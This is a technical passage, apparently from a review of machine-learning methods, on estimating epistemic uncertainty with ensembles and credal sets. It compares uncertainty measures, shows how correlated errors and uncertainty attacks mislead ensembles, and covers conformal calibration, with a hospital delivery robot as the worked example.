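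With the VGG16 architecture, the student took 2.26 seconds to process the CIFAR-10 test set on one P100 graphics processor, and each of the five teachers took 2.22 seconds. Running the student instead of all five teachers saves time only in use, because the teachers must still be trained first, and an epoch (one pass through the data) took 660 seconds for the student and 130 for a teacher. In detecting house numbers, the student's epistemic uncertainty scored 93.6, compared with 90.0 for the teachers' average. With the larger ResNet50, the scores were 96.7 and 89.5.

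As in the comparison above, these figures use different uncertainty formulas for the student and its teachers. If the ResNet50 ensemble is scored by the total entropy of its average forecast, its score rises to 94.9 and most of the student's lead disappears. The student also loses the good calibration that makes ensembles attractive. With VGG16, its calibration error was 6.7 per cent, against 1.5 per cent for the teachers. Larger ensembles of 15, 25 or 30 teachers brought no clear improvement. Wang and colleagues expect trouble with hundreds of classes, because nearly all the probabilities and widths would be close to zero and hard to learn. Another weakness is that the student learns the teachers' disagreement only from training images, so the width it gives for an unfamiliar input is an extrapolation by one network.

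Some networks produce a set of probabilities without an ensemble or a threshold. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) develops a random-set network, which can assign probability to a group of outcomes, such as "stop short or collide", without dividing it between them. These undivided probabilities determine a credal set. Credal Bayesian deep learning starts with a set of priors over the network's weights.

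### From images to runs of a controller

Nearly all of these results come from image classification, with some from text and tabular data, and none of the experiments involves a closed loop. The methods still partly apply to controllers, because predicting whether a run will end at the goal, short of it or in a collision is a three-class classification task, and every construction above can produce a credal set for it. If the outcomes have different utilities, the hull is the better choice, as the robot's wider interval of 0.20 to 0.80 shows.

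A continuous score, such as the time to the goal or the smallest distance to an obstacle, has no classes over which to take a minimum and a maximum. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* outlines an extension in which the credal set consists of all weighted mixtures of the members' normal distributions, but leaves testing it to future work. This set gives bounds in the same way as any other hull. For the robot in front of the wall, it gives an expected stopping distance between 0.8 and 1.2 metres and a crash probability between practically zero and 16 per cent. If only the expected score matters, the smallest and largest of the members' predicted means are enough, which is the idea behind the imprecise neural network.

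The training methods need more care. Weighting by loss works with any loss function that yields a probabilistic prediction, including the usual one for normal distributions. But in regression, a large loss can come from noise in a run. If the robot slipped on a spilled drink, a network trained to focus on its worst predictions will fit the accident, and the resulting disagreement between networks will mix aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. Decalibration, in the form that Hofman and colleagues tested, requires logits, which a network that predicts a mean and a variance does not have. One could instead shift the mean and stretch the variance under the same likelihood threshold, but their experiments don't show how well that would work.

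The likelihood threshold applies to any probabilistic model, provided the examples are independent, but examples taken from recordings of a controller rarely are. Suppose an engineer takes the ten runs with 8 successes, cuts each into ten video frames, and labels every frame with the outcome of its run. The data set now appears to hold 80 successes in 100 cases, and the plausible range for the success probability shrinks from 0.50–0.96 to 0.72–0.87, although the robot has made no new runs.

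## What disagreement between networks measures and what it misses

A program that decides when to stop a robot or call for help compares a number with a threshold, so engineers usually reduce a credal set to a single number. Different ways of doing this can rank the same ensembles differently. All of them measure how far the networks differ from one another, so the result can be low even when the forecast is badly wrong, because the networks can closely agree on the same error.

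### Reducing a credal set to one number

The simplest measure is the interval width, U(f) − L(f), which is 0.40 for the delivery robot's payoff. Maximum mean imprecision, in its usual version, is the largest width over all events, including combined ones such as "stop short or collide". For the robot, the largest width is 0.21, for the event of stopping short.

Researchers compare such measures against lists of conditions, two of which matter most here. A measure should be zero when, and only when, the credal set contains a single distribution. It should also be monotone, meaning that its value for a credal set is never larger than its value for a set containing that one. The width of the payoff interval is monotone, but it can be zero when the networks disagree. For example, the forecasts (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.70, 0.30, 0) both give an expected payoff of 0.70. The zero width does no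 harm as long as only that payoff matters. If the hospital doubled the penalty for a collision to 20, the same forecasts would give expected payoffs of 0.50 and 0.70.

In *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure*, Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023) found that a credal set's volume, which should grow with ignorance, is a good measure of it for two outcomes but not for more. With two outcomes, the set is a segment and its volume is its length. With three, volume means area, so the segment between two networks' forecasts has a volume of zero however much the networks disagree about the robot. The same problem arises when a few networks forecast many classes. The set spanned by five networks' forecasts has at most four dimensions, whereas the space of distributions over ten classes has nine, so the set's volume is always zero.

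One possible repair is to measure each set in its own dimension, by length for a segment and by area for a triangle. But a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 0.01 has an area of only 0.0025, although it contains a segment of length 0.5. The smaller set then has the larger value, which breaks monotonicity. Sale and colleagues also tried lifting the smaller set into the larger space, but this can break monotonicity too. Volume is also very sensitive to the set's boundary when there are many classes. If we shrink a full-dimensional set by 10 per cent in every direction, it keeps 81 per cent of its volume with three classes, 39 per cent with ten, and 0.003 per cent with a hundred. Designers often choose the boundary somewhat arbitrarily, so a measure should not depend on it this much.

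The credal methods in the earlier image comparison used the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set as their score. This difference meets both conditions, since enlarging a set cannot lower the highest entropy or raise the lowest. But entropy changes quickly near certainty and slowly near an even split, so equally wide intervals can get very different scores. With two outcomes, an interval from 0 to 0.2 for the probability of one of them scores 0.72 bits, while an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.03. The score also reaches its maximum too soon, because the interval from 0 to 0.5 scores 1 bit, the same as total ignorance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out the same fault with three outcomes, where every credal set that contains the even distribution and one certain outcome gets the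 same score, whatever its shape.

The generalised Hartley measure, which Abellán and Moral introduced in 2000, measures how much probability the set leaves undivided between outcomes. In the robot's set, the lower probability is 0.70 for reaching the goal, 0.08 for stopping short, and 0.95 for one or the other. The remaining 0.17 belongs to the pair, but the forecasts do not determine how to divide it. The measure multiplies each such amount by the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that share it and adds the results, which gives 0.23 bits for the robot. It is monotone, and it is zero for a single distribution, but the number of possible groups of outcomes doubles with each additional outcome, so the measure soon becomes impractical to compute.

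### Distance as a measure

González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, object to the entropy difference because it is only the remainder after subtracting one quantity from another, without a clear meaning of its own. They propose half the diameter of the credal set Q instead:

EU(Q) = ½ max { d(P, P′) : P and P′ in Q }.

The distance d between P and P′ is the largest difference between the expected values they give to any function in a chosen collection of test functions. If the collection consists of all events, d is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. The largest distance within a hull is always between two of its corners, so a program only has to compare each pair of networks. Networks 1 and 3 are furthest apart, with a distance of 0.21, so the robot's value is 0.105. This is exactly half the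 maximum mean imprecision, as it is for every credal set when the test functions are events.

The measure is bounded, continuous and monotone. If the test functions can distinguish any two distributions, it is zero only when the set contains a single distribution. In the same framework, total uncertainty is 1 minus the largest lower probability of any outcome, which is 0.30 for the robot. Aleatoric uncertainty is a range, because the distributions in the set imply different amounts of randomness. For each distribution, it is 1 minus the probability of the most likely outcome, which gives a range of 0.10 to 0.30 for the robot.

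González-García and colleagues tested their distance measure by selective prediction, in which a classifier sets aside its most uncertain cases, as in the earlier tissue experiment. On 59 tabular data sets with at most ten classes, the average area under the accuracy curve was 86.8 per cent for the distance, 87.1 for the generalised Hartley measure and 79.5 for the entropy difference. The distance took 0.004 seconds per test set, while the other two took about nine seconds each. Its main advantage over the Hartley measure is therefore speed, since their accuracy was about the same. On five data sets with more classes, the distance scored 89.8 and the entropy difference 84.5, but no Hartley result was given.

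A designer should still be careful with all of these measures, as the robot example shows. Only network 2 gives a collision a probability of 0.05. The table shows how removing that network from the ensemble affects each measure.

| Measure | All three networks | Without network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the payoff interval | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Half-diameter (total variation) | 0.105 | 0.105 |
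| Generalised Hartley | 0.23 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Entropy difference (hull) | 0.41 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Area, as a share of all forecasts | 0.7% | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.045 bits | 0.056 bits |

The payoff interval shrinks to a quarter of its width because the networks now almost agree about collisions. Most of the other measures barely change, since they give a collision no more weight than any other outcome. But if the payoff is the only test function, the half-diameter is half the width of the payoff interval and falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The payoff interval therefore belongs to the same family of measures, and it is the most useful member for a controller with a known score. Its disadvantage is that one test function cannot tell all distributions apart.

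The half-diameter depends only on the two most distant forecasts, so one badly calibrated network can determine it. González-García and colleagues acknowledge this but blame the credal set for misrepresenting the uncertainty. The payoff interval has the same weakness.

### Sets compared with second-order distributions

The last row of the table, mutual information, uses a second-order distribution instead of a set, here equal weights on the three networks. Mutual information is the entropy of the networks' average forecast minus the average entropy of their individual forecasts. The earlier image comparison used it as the averaged deep ensemble's score. It rises when network 2 is removed, because network 2's forecast lay between the other two and reduced the average disagreement. A monotone measure on sets cannot rise when a network is removed.

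Wang and colleagues compared second-order distributions with credal sets by building both from the same forecasts. Earlier comparisons used networks that differed in architecture or training, so nobody could tell what caused a difference in the results. The forecasts came from ordinary deep ensembles of five networks, three kinds of ensemble that need less computation and have four members each, and two approximate Bayesian methods that produced ten forecasts from one network. The second-order distribution weighted the forecasts equally, and the credal set was the box of intervals around them. The researchers ran each configuration ten times and tested three measures for each representation.

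The distribution-based measures were mutual information, label-wise variance (which uses the same subtraction as mutual information, but with variances instead of entropies) and a Wasserstein distance, which adds up the forecasts' distances from the most central point. The table gives results for three of the tests, averaged over the six kinds of model. The figures for house numbers and ships are AUROC percentages. The tissue figures are areas under the curve of accuracy as the classifier sets aside uncertain tiles from hospitals with unfamiliar scanners.

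| Representation and measure | House numbers | Corrupted ship images | Tissue from other scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution: mutual information | 76.6 | 82.5 | 96.4 |
| Distribution: label-wise variance | 76.9 | 83.0 | 96.7 |
| Distribution: Wasserstein distance | 81.7 | 85.1 | 96.8 |
| Set: entropy difference | 78.0 | 79.3 | 96.1 |
| Set: generalised Hartley | 83.0 | 85.6 | 96.8 |
| Set: maximum mean imprecision | 80.4 | 84.6 | 96.8 |

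The choice of measure matters more than the choice between sets and distributions. On house numbers, the best set-based measure, the Hartley measure, beats the best distribution-based one by 1.3 points, but it beats the entropy difference, computed from the same sets, by 5.0. Its lead is small but consistent, as it significantly outperformed all five alternatives there in each of the six kinds of model. In selective prediction, the Wasserstein distance did significantly better in more of the tests, but the differences were tiny, partly because the classifiers were already so accurate that rejecting different images changed little.

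These results also affect the image comparisons in the previous section. The entropy difference came last in both ship detection tests and in all four selective prediction tests in the main results, so a credal method that uses it as its score may do worse than the same sets would with a different score. The study covers only classification and box-shaped sets, and it does not show which representation gives the better bound on an expected payoff.

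Supporters of sets of probabilities can repeat Walley's objection that thin evidence does not justify exact weights. They can add that mutual information depends on where the forecasts lie as well as how far apart they are. If two networks give an event probabilities of 0 and 0.4, their mutual information is 0.24 bits, but at 0.3 and 0.7 it is only 0.12 bits, although the gap is the same. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports this as a known weakness when networks give diffuse but different forecasts.

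Averaging a divergence over all pairs of members can avoid part of this problem. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, has no upper limit, so one network that gives an outcome almost zero probability can dominate the average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded and more stable, but it reacts less to disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg do not say which is the better detector, because that depends on the ensemble and the shift.

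Supporters of distributions can answer that a set doesn't show how many networks gave each forecast. If 19 networks give the robot a 0.9 chance of success and one gives 0.7, the credal set is the same as if ten had given each number, but the average distance from the median is 0.01 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. Sets also widen as the ensemble grows. For independent normal forecasts, the expected range is 2.3 standard deviations with five networks and 3.7 with twenty, so a width threshold chosen for one ensemble will not suit the other.

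Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information as a practical measure. It estimates how much uncertainty about the outcome would disappear if we learned which parameters were right, which is what we need to know to decide what data to collect next. This works if training responds to new data in an approximately Bayesian way. The argument strongly supports using mutual information to choose the robot's next fifty braking tests, but gives weaker support for using it to approve a run today.

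### Why agreement is not evidence of accuracy

Both representations start from the same forecasts, so neither can recover information that the forecasts lack. To see how much can be missing, suppose M networks predict the robot's stopping distance, each with an error of mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ ≥ 0. We can then write each error as the sum of a part shared by all the networks, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that network, with variance (1 − ρ)σ².

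When we compare the networks with one another, the shared part cancels. The expected spread between them, meaning the sample variance with M − 1 in the denominator, is therefore

σ²(1 − ρ).

When we average the forecasts, the separate parts partly cancel but the shared part stays. The variance of the average's error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

Gillis and Trappenberg credit Ueda and Nakano (1996) with the general decomposition of ensemble error, in which the members' diversity appears as a covariance. The table gives the square roots of the two variances for five networks with σ = 1.

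| Correlation of errors | Spread between networks | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

When the networks' errors are independent, the spread of their forecasts overstates the error of the average forecast. When the correlation between their errors exceeds 0.44, the spread understates that error, and at a correlation of 0.9 the error is three times the spread. Suppose each network's forecast of the stopping distance on polished stone is typically off by 20 centimetres, and the correlation is 0.9. The forecasts will then have a spread of about 6 centimetres, while their average is off by about 19. An engineer who sees only the forecasts would conclude that they are accurate on stone.

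Training more networks does not solve this. As M grows, the error at a correlation of 0.9 falls only from 0.96 to 0.95, and the expected spread stays at 0.32. ρ also cannot be estimated from the forecasts alone, because a small spread can come from small errors or from large shared ones. Telling these apart requires comparing the forecasts with true outcomes, which is why calibration on held-out runs comes next. If all the networks are biased in the same direction, the bias adds to the error but not to the spread.

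High correlation between the networks is plausible in practice because they learn from the same data. If every braking test took place on linoleum, all the networks may apply the same pattern to stone.

### How often the range contains the truth

Credal sets use the range of the forecasts, not their standard deviation, so one might hope that the lowest and highest values allow for some error. The ideal case is one in which the true stopping distance behaves like one more independent draw from the same distribution as the networks' forecasts. With k networks there are then k + 1 values, and the truth is equally likely to have any position in their order. It falls outside the range only if it is the smallest or the largest, which has a probability of 2/(k + 1). The range therefore contains it with probability

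(k − 1)/(k + 1).

The shape of the distribution does not matter, as long as exact ties have probability zero. Coverage is 50 per cent with three networks, 67 per cent with five and 90 per cent with twenty. Reaching 95 per cent takes 39 networks, and 99 per cent takes 199. Most of the ensembles in the experiments above had between four and twenty members, so even in the ideal case the raw range would miss the true value at least about one time in ten.

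If the truth is itself a random draw, every network misses it partly for the same reason, and the correlation between their errors is one half, which is already less favourable than independence. At a correlation of 0.9, with normally distributed errors, the range of three networks' predictions contains the truth about 22 per cent of the time, and the range of five about 29 per cent. Even with 39 networks, the figure is only a little over 50 per cent. A designer who takes the raw range as a bound is therefore relying on an assumption about the errors that cannot be checked from the ensemble alone.

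### Networks that fail together

The correlation has to be measured, and some of the clearest evidence of shared errors comes from a program that searches for them systematically. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits and ten to recognise clothing. They then chose 200 images from each data set that all ten networks classified correctly, since an ensemble looks most trustworthy in these cases.

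For every pair of networks, a verification program searched for a slightly altered version of each image that both would misclassify. Unlike a trial-and-error search, such a program can also prove that no such version exists. It found a shared failure in 49,978 of 108,000 searches (46 per cent), with rates of 31 per cent for digits and 61 per cent for clothing. The strongest of three faster search methods found only 27,703 failures, so an engineer who relied on it would have overestimated the networks' independence.

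Two networks can both be wrong about an image but choose different wrong answers, so some of these failures would still show up as disagreement. The program also searched for the worst nearby image, and such images may be rare in practice. Even so, the experiment shows that unanimous agreement on one image is weak evidence about images that look almost the same.

The proposed remedy is to choose members that rarely fail together. Networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy differed considerably in how often they shared failures. For one size of alteration, the average shared-failure rate per network was 8 to 12 per cent in one digit ensemble and 1 to 3 per cent in another. Amir and colleagues replaced the members that shared the most failures with networks that shared fewer. The new ensembles stayed correct under all small alterations for noticeably more of the 200 random test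 images, and their ordinary accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original.

The method does not scale well. A search involving two networks usually took a few seconds, but 35 per cent of the searches on a full five-network ensemble for digits were still unfinished after 24 hours. Each digit network had a single hidden layer of 30 neurons, which makes it far smaller than a network that drives a robot from camera images. The method also needs labelled images to search near, and nobody has these for a floor that the robot has not yet visited.

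### Larger networks that disagree less

Kirsch found that disagreement between networks can almost disappear as the networks get larger, although one might expect larger networks to give better estimates of epistemic uncertainty. He calls this effect epistemic uncertainty collapse. It is easiest to understand in an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Each member averages the forecasts of n networks, and as n grows, all the averages approach the same value. The members then agree, although the individual networks inside them disagree as much as before.

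The formulas above describe the same process for a predicted quantity. Averaging shrinks the part of the error specific to each network and keeps the shared part, so the averages are more correlated than the single networks. If single networks have a correlation of 0.5, averages over separate groups of twelve have a correlation of 0.92. The spread falls from 0.71σ for single networks to 0.20σ for the averages, but averaging adds no information about stone floors.

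Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. He grouped the same networks in different ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them fell, even on unfamiliar images of house numbers. Detection of those images also worsened modestly, but enough to remove the usual advantage of ensembles over simpler methods.

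He then trained ensembles of ten simple digit classifiers of increasing width. The wider networks were about as accurate as the narrow ones but disagreed less, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. His explanation is that a wide network averages over many internal units and so already acts as an ensemble. The evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it. The practical harm is also uncertain. The wider digit classifiers became slightly better at ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones, but Fellaji and Pennerath, who reported the effect in 2024, found that detection declined markedly for similar networks on CIFAR-10.

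For a controller, the size of the disagreement matters as well as the ranking. If engineers replace the robot's networks with larger ones and the payoff interval shrinks from 0.40 to 0.20, they cannot assume that the new networks are more accurate. The new ensemble's disagreement may also never reach the threshold they chose for the old one.

Kirsch proposes recovering the hidden disagreement by splitting a large network into smaller ones. For a digit classifier, he trained ten masks, each selecting part of the network's weights, so that the smaller networks stayed accurate but differed as much as possible. The ensemble had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks. But when he ranked images by total entropy, the ensemble was worse than the original network at detecting unfamiliar ones.

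Kirsch also tested large image classifiers that other researchers had already trained. These networks average their outputs over different regions of an image. By removing that step, he obtained up to 49 separate predictions from one convolutional network. The largest extracted ensembles were better than the original networks at identifying which images to reject, but their calibration was worse throughout. After he rescaled the confidence of the original networks, the advantage remained only among images with low uncertainty. He describes the results as mixed. The masks are also chosen partly to make the parts differ, so the amount of disagreement they recover partly reflects how much weight the designer gave that goal.

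### Disagreement under distribution shift

Disagreement can still be useful in new conditions, despite shared errors and collapse. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it usually rose on unfamiliar images. But a familiar photograph had higher uncertainty than an unfamiliar image of a house number in 17 per cent of comparisons using the generalised Hartley measure, and in 23 per cent using mutual information.

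The results on tissue images are more encouraging. With the generalised Hartley measure, the area under the accuracy curve was 96.3 per cent on new images from the familiar hospitals and 96.8 per cent on images from hospitals with other scanners, so disagreement still helped identify errors after the equipment changed. But this score also depends on the classifier's overall accuracy. Like AUROC, it tests only how the uncertainties are ranked, so intervals that are ten times too narrow could score just as well.

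The amount of disagreement also depends on how the designer obtains the ensemble's members. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, independently trained networks reach different solutions and differ most in their forecasts. Methods that draw several forecasts from one training run tend to stay close to a single solution. The members of a batch ensemble, which share most of their weights, make almost identical forecasts. Such methods save computation but lose some of the disagreement that the engineer wanted to measure.

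When networks are trained independently, chance still determines which solutions they reach. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, argue that ensembles underestimate epistemic uncertainty because their training searches only for models that fit the data well. A model that fits slightly less well but makes a very different forecast can matter more. Their method searches for models that are plausible given the data but disagree with a reference model. They report that it estimates epistemic uncertainty with less error than deep ensembles and performs better on difficult image tasks.

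For the robot, such a search might find a network that fits all the linoleum tests but predicts a much longer stopping distance on stone. The interval would rightly widen, because the linoleum tests don't settle how far the robot travels on stone before stopping. The search still cannot produce a forecast that the network architecture is unable to represent, and the engineers must decide how much worse a model may fit before they stop counting it as plausible.

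### Inputs that make an ensemble confidently wrong

Attackers can also create agreement between networks. Most research on adversarial inputs concerns small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) distinguishes these from changes that target the uncertainty estimate. An over-confidence attack lowers the reported uncertainty, which could let a robot continue when it should stop. An under-confidence attack raises it, which could make the robot stop for no reason.

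*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) tested over-confidence attacks on several methods and concluded that none of them was robust. The deep ensemble was the least robust, which surprised the researchers. The ensemble may be vulnerable because an attacker who knows all its members can search for an input on which they agree. The attacks also worked in an initial test on image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel.

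Attacks can also work on unfamiliar inputs, where the networks in an ensemble are supposed to disagree. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) applied small changes to images from outside the training data. In one example, a method that estimates uncertainty from a single network was about 50 per cent confident before the attack and more than 90 per cent confident in a wrong class afterwards. A system that refers images to a human when confidence is below 90 per cent would have referred the original image but not the altered one. Larger changes generally made the attack more effective, but on images of house numbers they made an ordinary deep ensemble more uncertain, so it rejected more images.

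The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. An ensemble trained this way still gave a wrong class a confidence above 90 per cent under this attack. Two other defences deal with confidence directly. One trains the network on examples altered to make its confidence as misleading as possible. The other, compression scaling, moves low confidence scores into a higher range after training, but rescaling cannot make networks disagree about an input on which they agree. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* notes that nearly all work on such attacks up to 2024 concerned the confidence of single networks, with only one earlier study of epistemic uncertainty.

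## Calibrating the bounds on held-out runs

Comparing an ensemble's forecasts with held-out runs reveals errors that its members share, which their disagreement cannot show. Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, uses this comparison to size an interval with known coverage. The coverage holds however wrong or correlated the networks are, provided that the held-out runs and future runs are exchangeable. Most of the difficulties in applying the method to controllers come from that assumption.

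### Split conformal prediction

Suppose three networks predict the delivery robot's clearance, the smallest distance to any obstacle during a run, from the conditions at the start. For one start state they predict 0.42, 0.48 and 0.55 metres, which gives a raw interval from 0.42 to 0.55. The engineers calibrate such intervals in four steps:

1. They train the networks on one set of runs and then leave them unchanged.
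2. They collect n further runs and record an error for each, max(ℓ − y, y − u), where ℓ and u are the lowest and highest forecasts and y is the actual clearance. The error is negative when y lies inside the raw interval.
3. They sort the errors and take the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the share of misses they accept and the brackets mean rounding up. This error is τ.
4. For a new run they report the interval from ℓ − τ to u + τ.

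With 99 calibration runs and a target of 95 per cent, the rank is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.11 metres, the interval for the start state above runs from 0.31 to 0.66 metres. If the raw intervals are too wide, τ is negative and the last step narrows them.

The proof assumes only that the 99 calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same whatever their order. Independent runs under the same conditions qualify. If ties have probability zero, the new run's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. It is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error exactly when its rank is 95 or lower, which has probability 95/100. Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, the coverage from n calibration runs is at least the target 1 − ε and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1).

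The argument fails if the engineers calibrate on runs also used for training, because the networks fit those runs unusually well. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, the required rank for a 95 per cent interval is larger than n, and the only valid interval is infinite. A finite 99 per cent interval requires at least 99 runs.

The raw range of three forecasts contained the truth 50 per cent of the time in the ideal case and 22 per cent when the errors had a correlation of 0.9. Calibration raised the coverage of both ensembles to 95 per cent, but the correlated one required a larger τ. The imprecise neural network similarly widens its interval by a constant.

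### What 95 per cent coverage means

The 95 per cent coverage is an average over new runs and over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected, but they have only one set. If the runs are independent and the errors have a continuous distribution, the coverage for a particular set of 99 runs follows a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5. Its mean is 0.95 and its standard deviation is √(0.95 × 0.05/101), or about 0.022. An unlucky set can therefore give intervals that cover only 91 per cent of future runs, and the engineers could not tell this from the calibration data. With 999 runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.007.

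Engineers who want confidence in their own calibration set can take a larger error from the sorted list. The figures below are for 99 runs.

| Error used | Average coverage | Chance that this set's coverage is below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 95th smallest | 95% | 44% |
| 96th | 96% | 26% |
| 97th | 97% | 12% |
| 98th | 98% | 4% |
| 99th (largest) | 99% | 0.6% |

Setting the bound at the 98th-smallest error instead of the 95th gives at least 95 per cent coverage with 96 per cent confidence. This is the more useful claim for a robot that a hospital approves once and then runs for years.

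Neither version guarantees coverage for a given start state. Suppose nine runs in ten take place on linoleum and one in ten on stone. Intervals that cover 99 per cent of the linoleum runs and 59 per cent of the stone runs have an average coverage of 95 per cent, which satisfies the guarantee. Lei and Wasserman proved in 2014 that, if start states vary continuously, no method can guarantee coverage at each start state for every possible distribution and still give finite intervals. The calibration data almost never include the exact state in question, and anything could happen there. Engineers can calibrate linoleum and stone separately to get a guarantee for each floor, but each floor then needs at least 19 runs of its own.

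### Calibrating a credal envelope

The constant τ is the same for every input, so a calibrated interval is wider on unfamiliar inputs only if the uncalibrated interval is already wider there. This is the reason to combine conformal prediction with credal sets. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) takes a set of plausible predictive distributions for each input, forms an interval from their lowest lower quantile to their highest upper quantile, and calibrates it with the four steps above.

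The three networks in the example predicted stopping distances of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each network's central 90 per cent interval is 0.33 metres wide, and the envelope around all three runs from 0.64 to 1.36. If calibration adds 0.05 metres on each side, the final width is 0.83. CREDO attributes 0.33 of this to aleatoric uncertainty, 0.40 to epistemic uncertainty and 0.10 to calibration. An engineer can see from the split why an interval is wide, but the accuracy of the labels depends on the quality of the networks. For example, an error that all three share is counted under calibration, although it is epistemic.

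Cabezas and colleagues draw their distributions from an approximate Bayesian model and discard the most extreme endpoints. An adaptive version discards fewer where training data are sparse, as measured by the distance to the nearest training examples. The guarantee still holds because the rule depends only on the inputs and the training data, not on the calibration outcomes.

Both versions of CREDO were tested on 12 tabular data sets with a coverage target of 90 per cent, using 56 per cent of each data set for training, 24 per cent for calibration and the rest for testing. This was repeated 30 times, and average coverage reached the target throughout. To check whether the intervals responded to unfamiliar inputs, their average width on outliers was divided by their average width on ordinary cases. On data about the strength of concrete, conformalized quantile regression, a standard method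 that ignores epistemic uncertainty, had a ratio of 0.83, so its intervals were narrower on average for unusual mixtures than for ordinary ones, even though it met the coverage guarantee. The adaptive version of CREDO had a ratio of 1.15. One of the two CREDO versions had the highest ratio on eight of the 12 data sets, and on the other four it was level with its rivals or slightly behind.

A calibrated interval bounds the score of a single run, including the part that varies by chance, whereas lower and upper previsions bound the expected score. Perfect knowledge of the robot would shrink the gap between the previsions to zero, but the interval for a single run would stay as wide as the run-to-run variation. Deriving a lower bound on the expected score from the interval requires a worst possible score m. If the lower end of the interval is ℓ and the coverage at that start state is 95 per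 cent, the expected score is at least 0.95ℓ + 0.05m. With ℓ = 0 for stopping short and m = −10 for a collision, this bound is −0.5. The calculation is the same as for a contaminated class with α = 0.05, and the result is just as sensitive to the worst outcome.

### Credal sets that cover a distribution

A credal set can also be calibrated to contain the true probabilities of the outcomes. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) apply the same four steps with distributions in place of scores. They measure the distance between the network's forecast and the true distribution for every calibration item, rank these distances, and use the one at the chosen rank as a radius. The credal set for a new forecast is all distributions within that radius of it. The same proof applies, so the set contains the true distribution with the chosen probability.

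A drawback of the method is that its calibration data must consist of distributions. Javanmardi and colleagues used the human labels in ChaosNLI. They took 500 sentence pairs for calibration and 500 for testing from a total of 3,113, and repeated the split ten times. The average coverage met or exceeded the target. *probly* (2026) includes the method in its benchmark and sets aside a fifth of such data to set the radius.

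For a robot, an engineer can approximate the distribution by replaying one start state many times in a simulator. After 100 replays, an estimated collision probability of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.017. Javanmardi and colleagues prove that the guarantee can hold despite this kind of noise if the engineer can bound it. If the noise changes the measured distance by more than some tolerance in at most a share δ of cases, the engineer can restore the original guarantee by calibrating for a miss rate of (ε − δ)/(1 − δ) and then adding the tolerance to the radius. With ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the engineer has to calibrate for a miss rate of 5.3 per cent. Javanmardi and colleagues describe the choice of δ and the tolerance as an open problem in general.

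*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) calibrates a small model against a large one, using only unlabelled data. The credal set of a robot's on-board network could similarly get its radius from a slow simulator, but it would then cover the simulator's forecast, and any error in the simulator would carry over into the set.

Such a ball also does not depend on the payoff. Each 0.01 of radius in total variation distance allows 0.01 of probability to move from reaching the goal to a collision, which lowers the expected payoff by 0.11. A radius of 0.10 around the average of the three networks' forecasts reduces the lower prevision from 0.53 to −0.57. The ensemble's hull gave a lower prevision of 0.30 but had no coverage guarantee.

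Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the effect of the hull's missing guarantee. For each credal set, they used a linear programme to compute the smallest set of labels that has 90 per cent coverage under every distribution in the credal set. The solution may include a label with a probability between 0 and 1. For the robot, it always includes reaching the goal and includes stopping short with probability 0.69. It never includes a collision, because 90 per cent coverage doesn't require it, so such sets are a poor basis for decisions about rare disasters.

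If the true distribution lies in the credal set, the label set has at least 90 per cent coverage for that input. The researchers checked this on data with many human labels per item, using hulls of ensemble forecasts. They then recalibrated the method so that at least 90 per cent of inputs should reach that coverage.

| Data (number of classes) | Inputs that reach 90% coverage, before / after | Average coverage, before / after | Labels per set, before / after |
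|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (10) | 52% / 90% | 90% / 98% | 1.09 / 1.45 |
| ChaosNLI sentences (3) | 61% / 91% | 89% / 95% | 2.00 / 2.40 |
| MRI scan quality (2) | 33% / 94% | 81% / 99% | 1.36 / 1.93 |

On the photographs, the uncalibrated sets' average coverage matched the target exactly, but barely half of the individual images reached it. Calibration fixed this on all three data sets, but on the scans it did so by giving both possible labels nearly every time, so a radiologist would learn almost nothing from the result.

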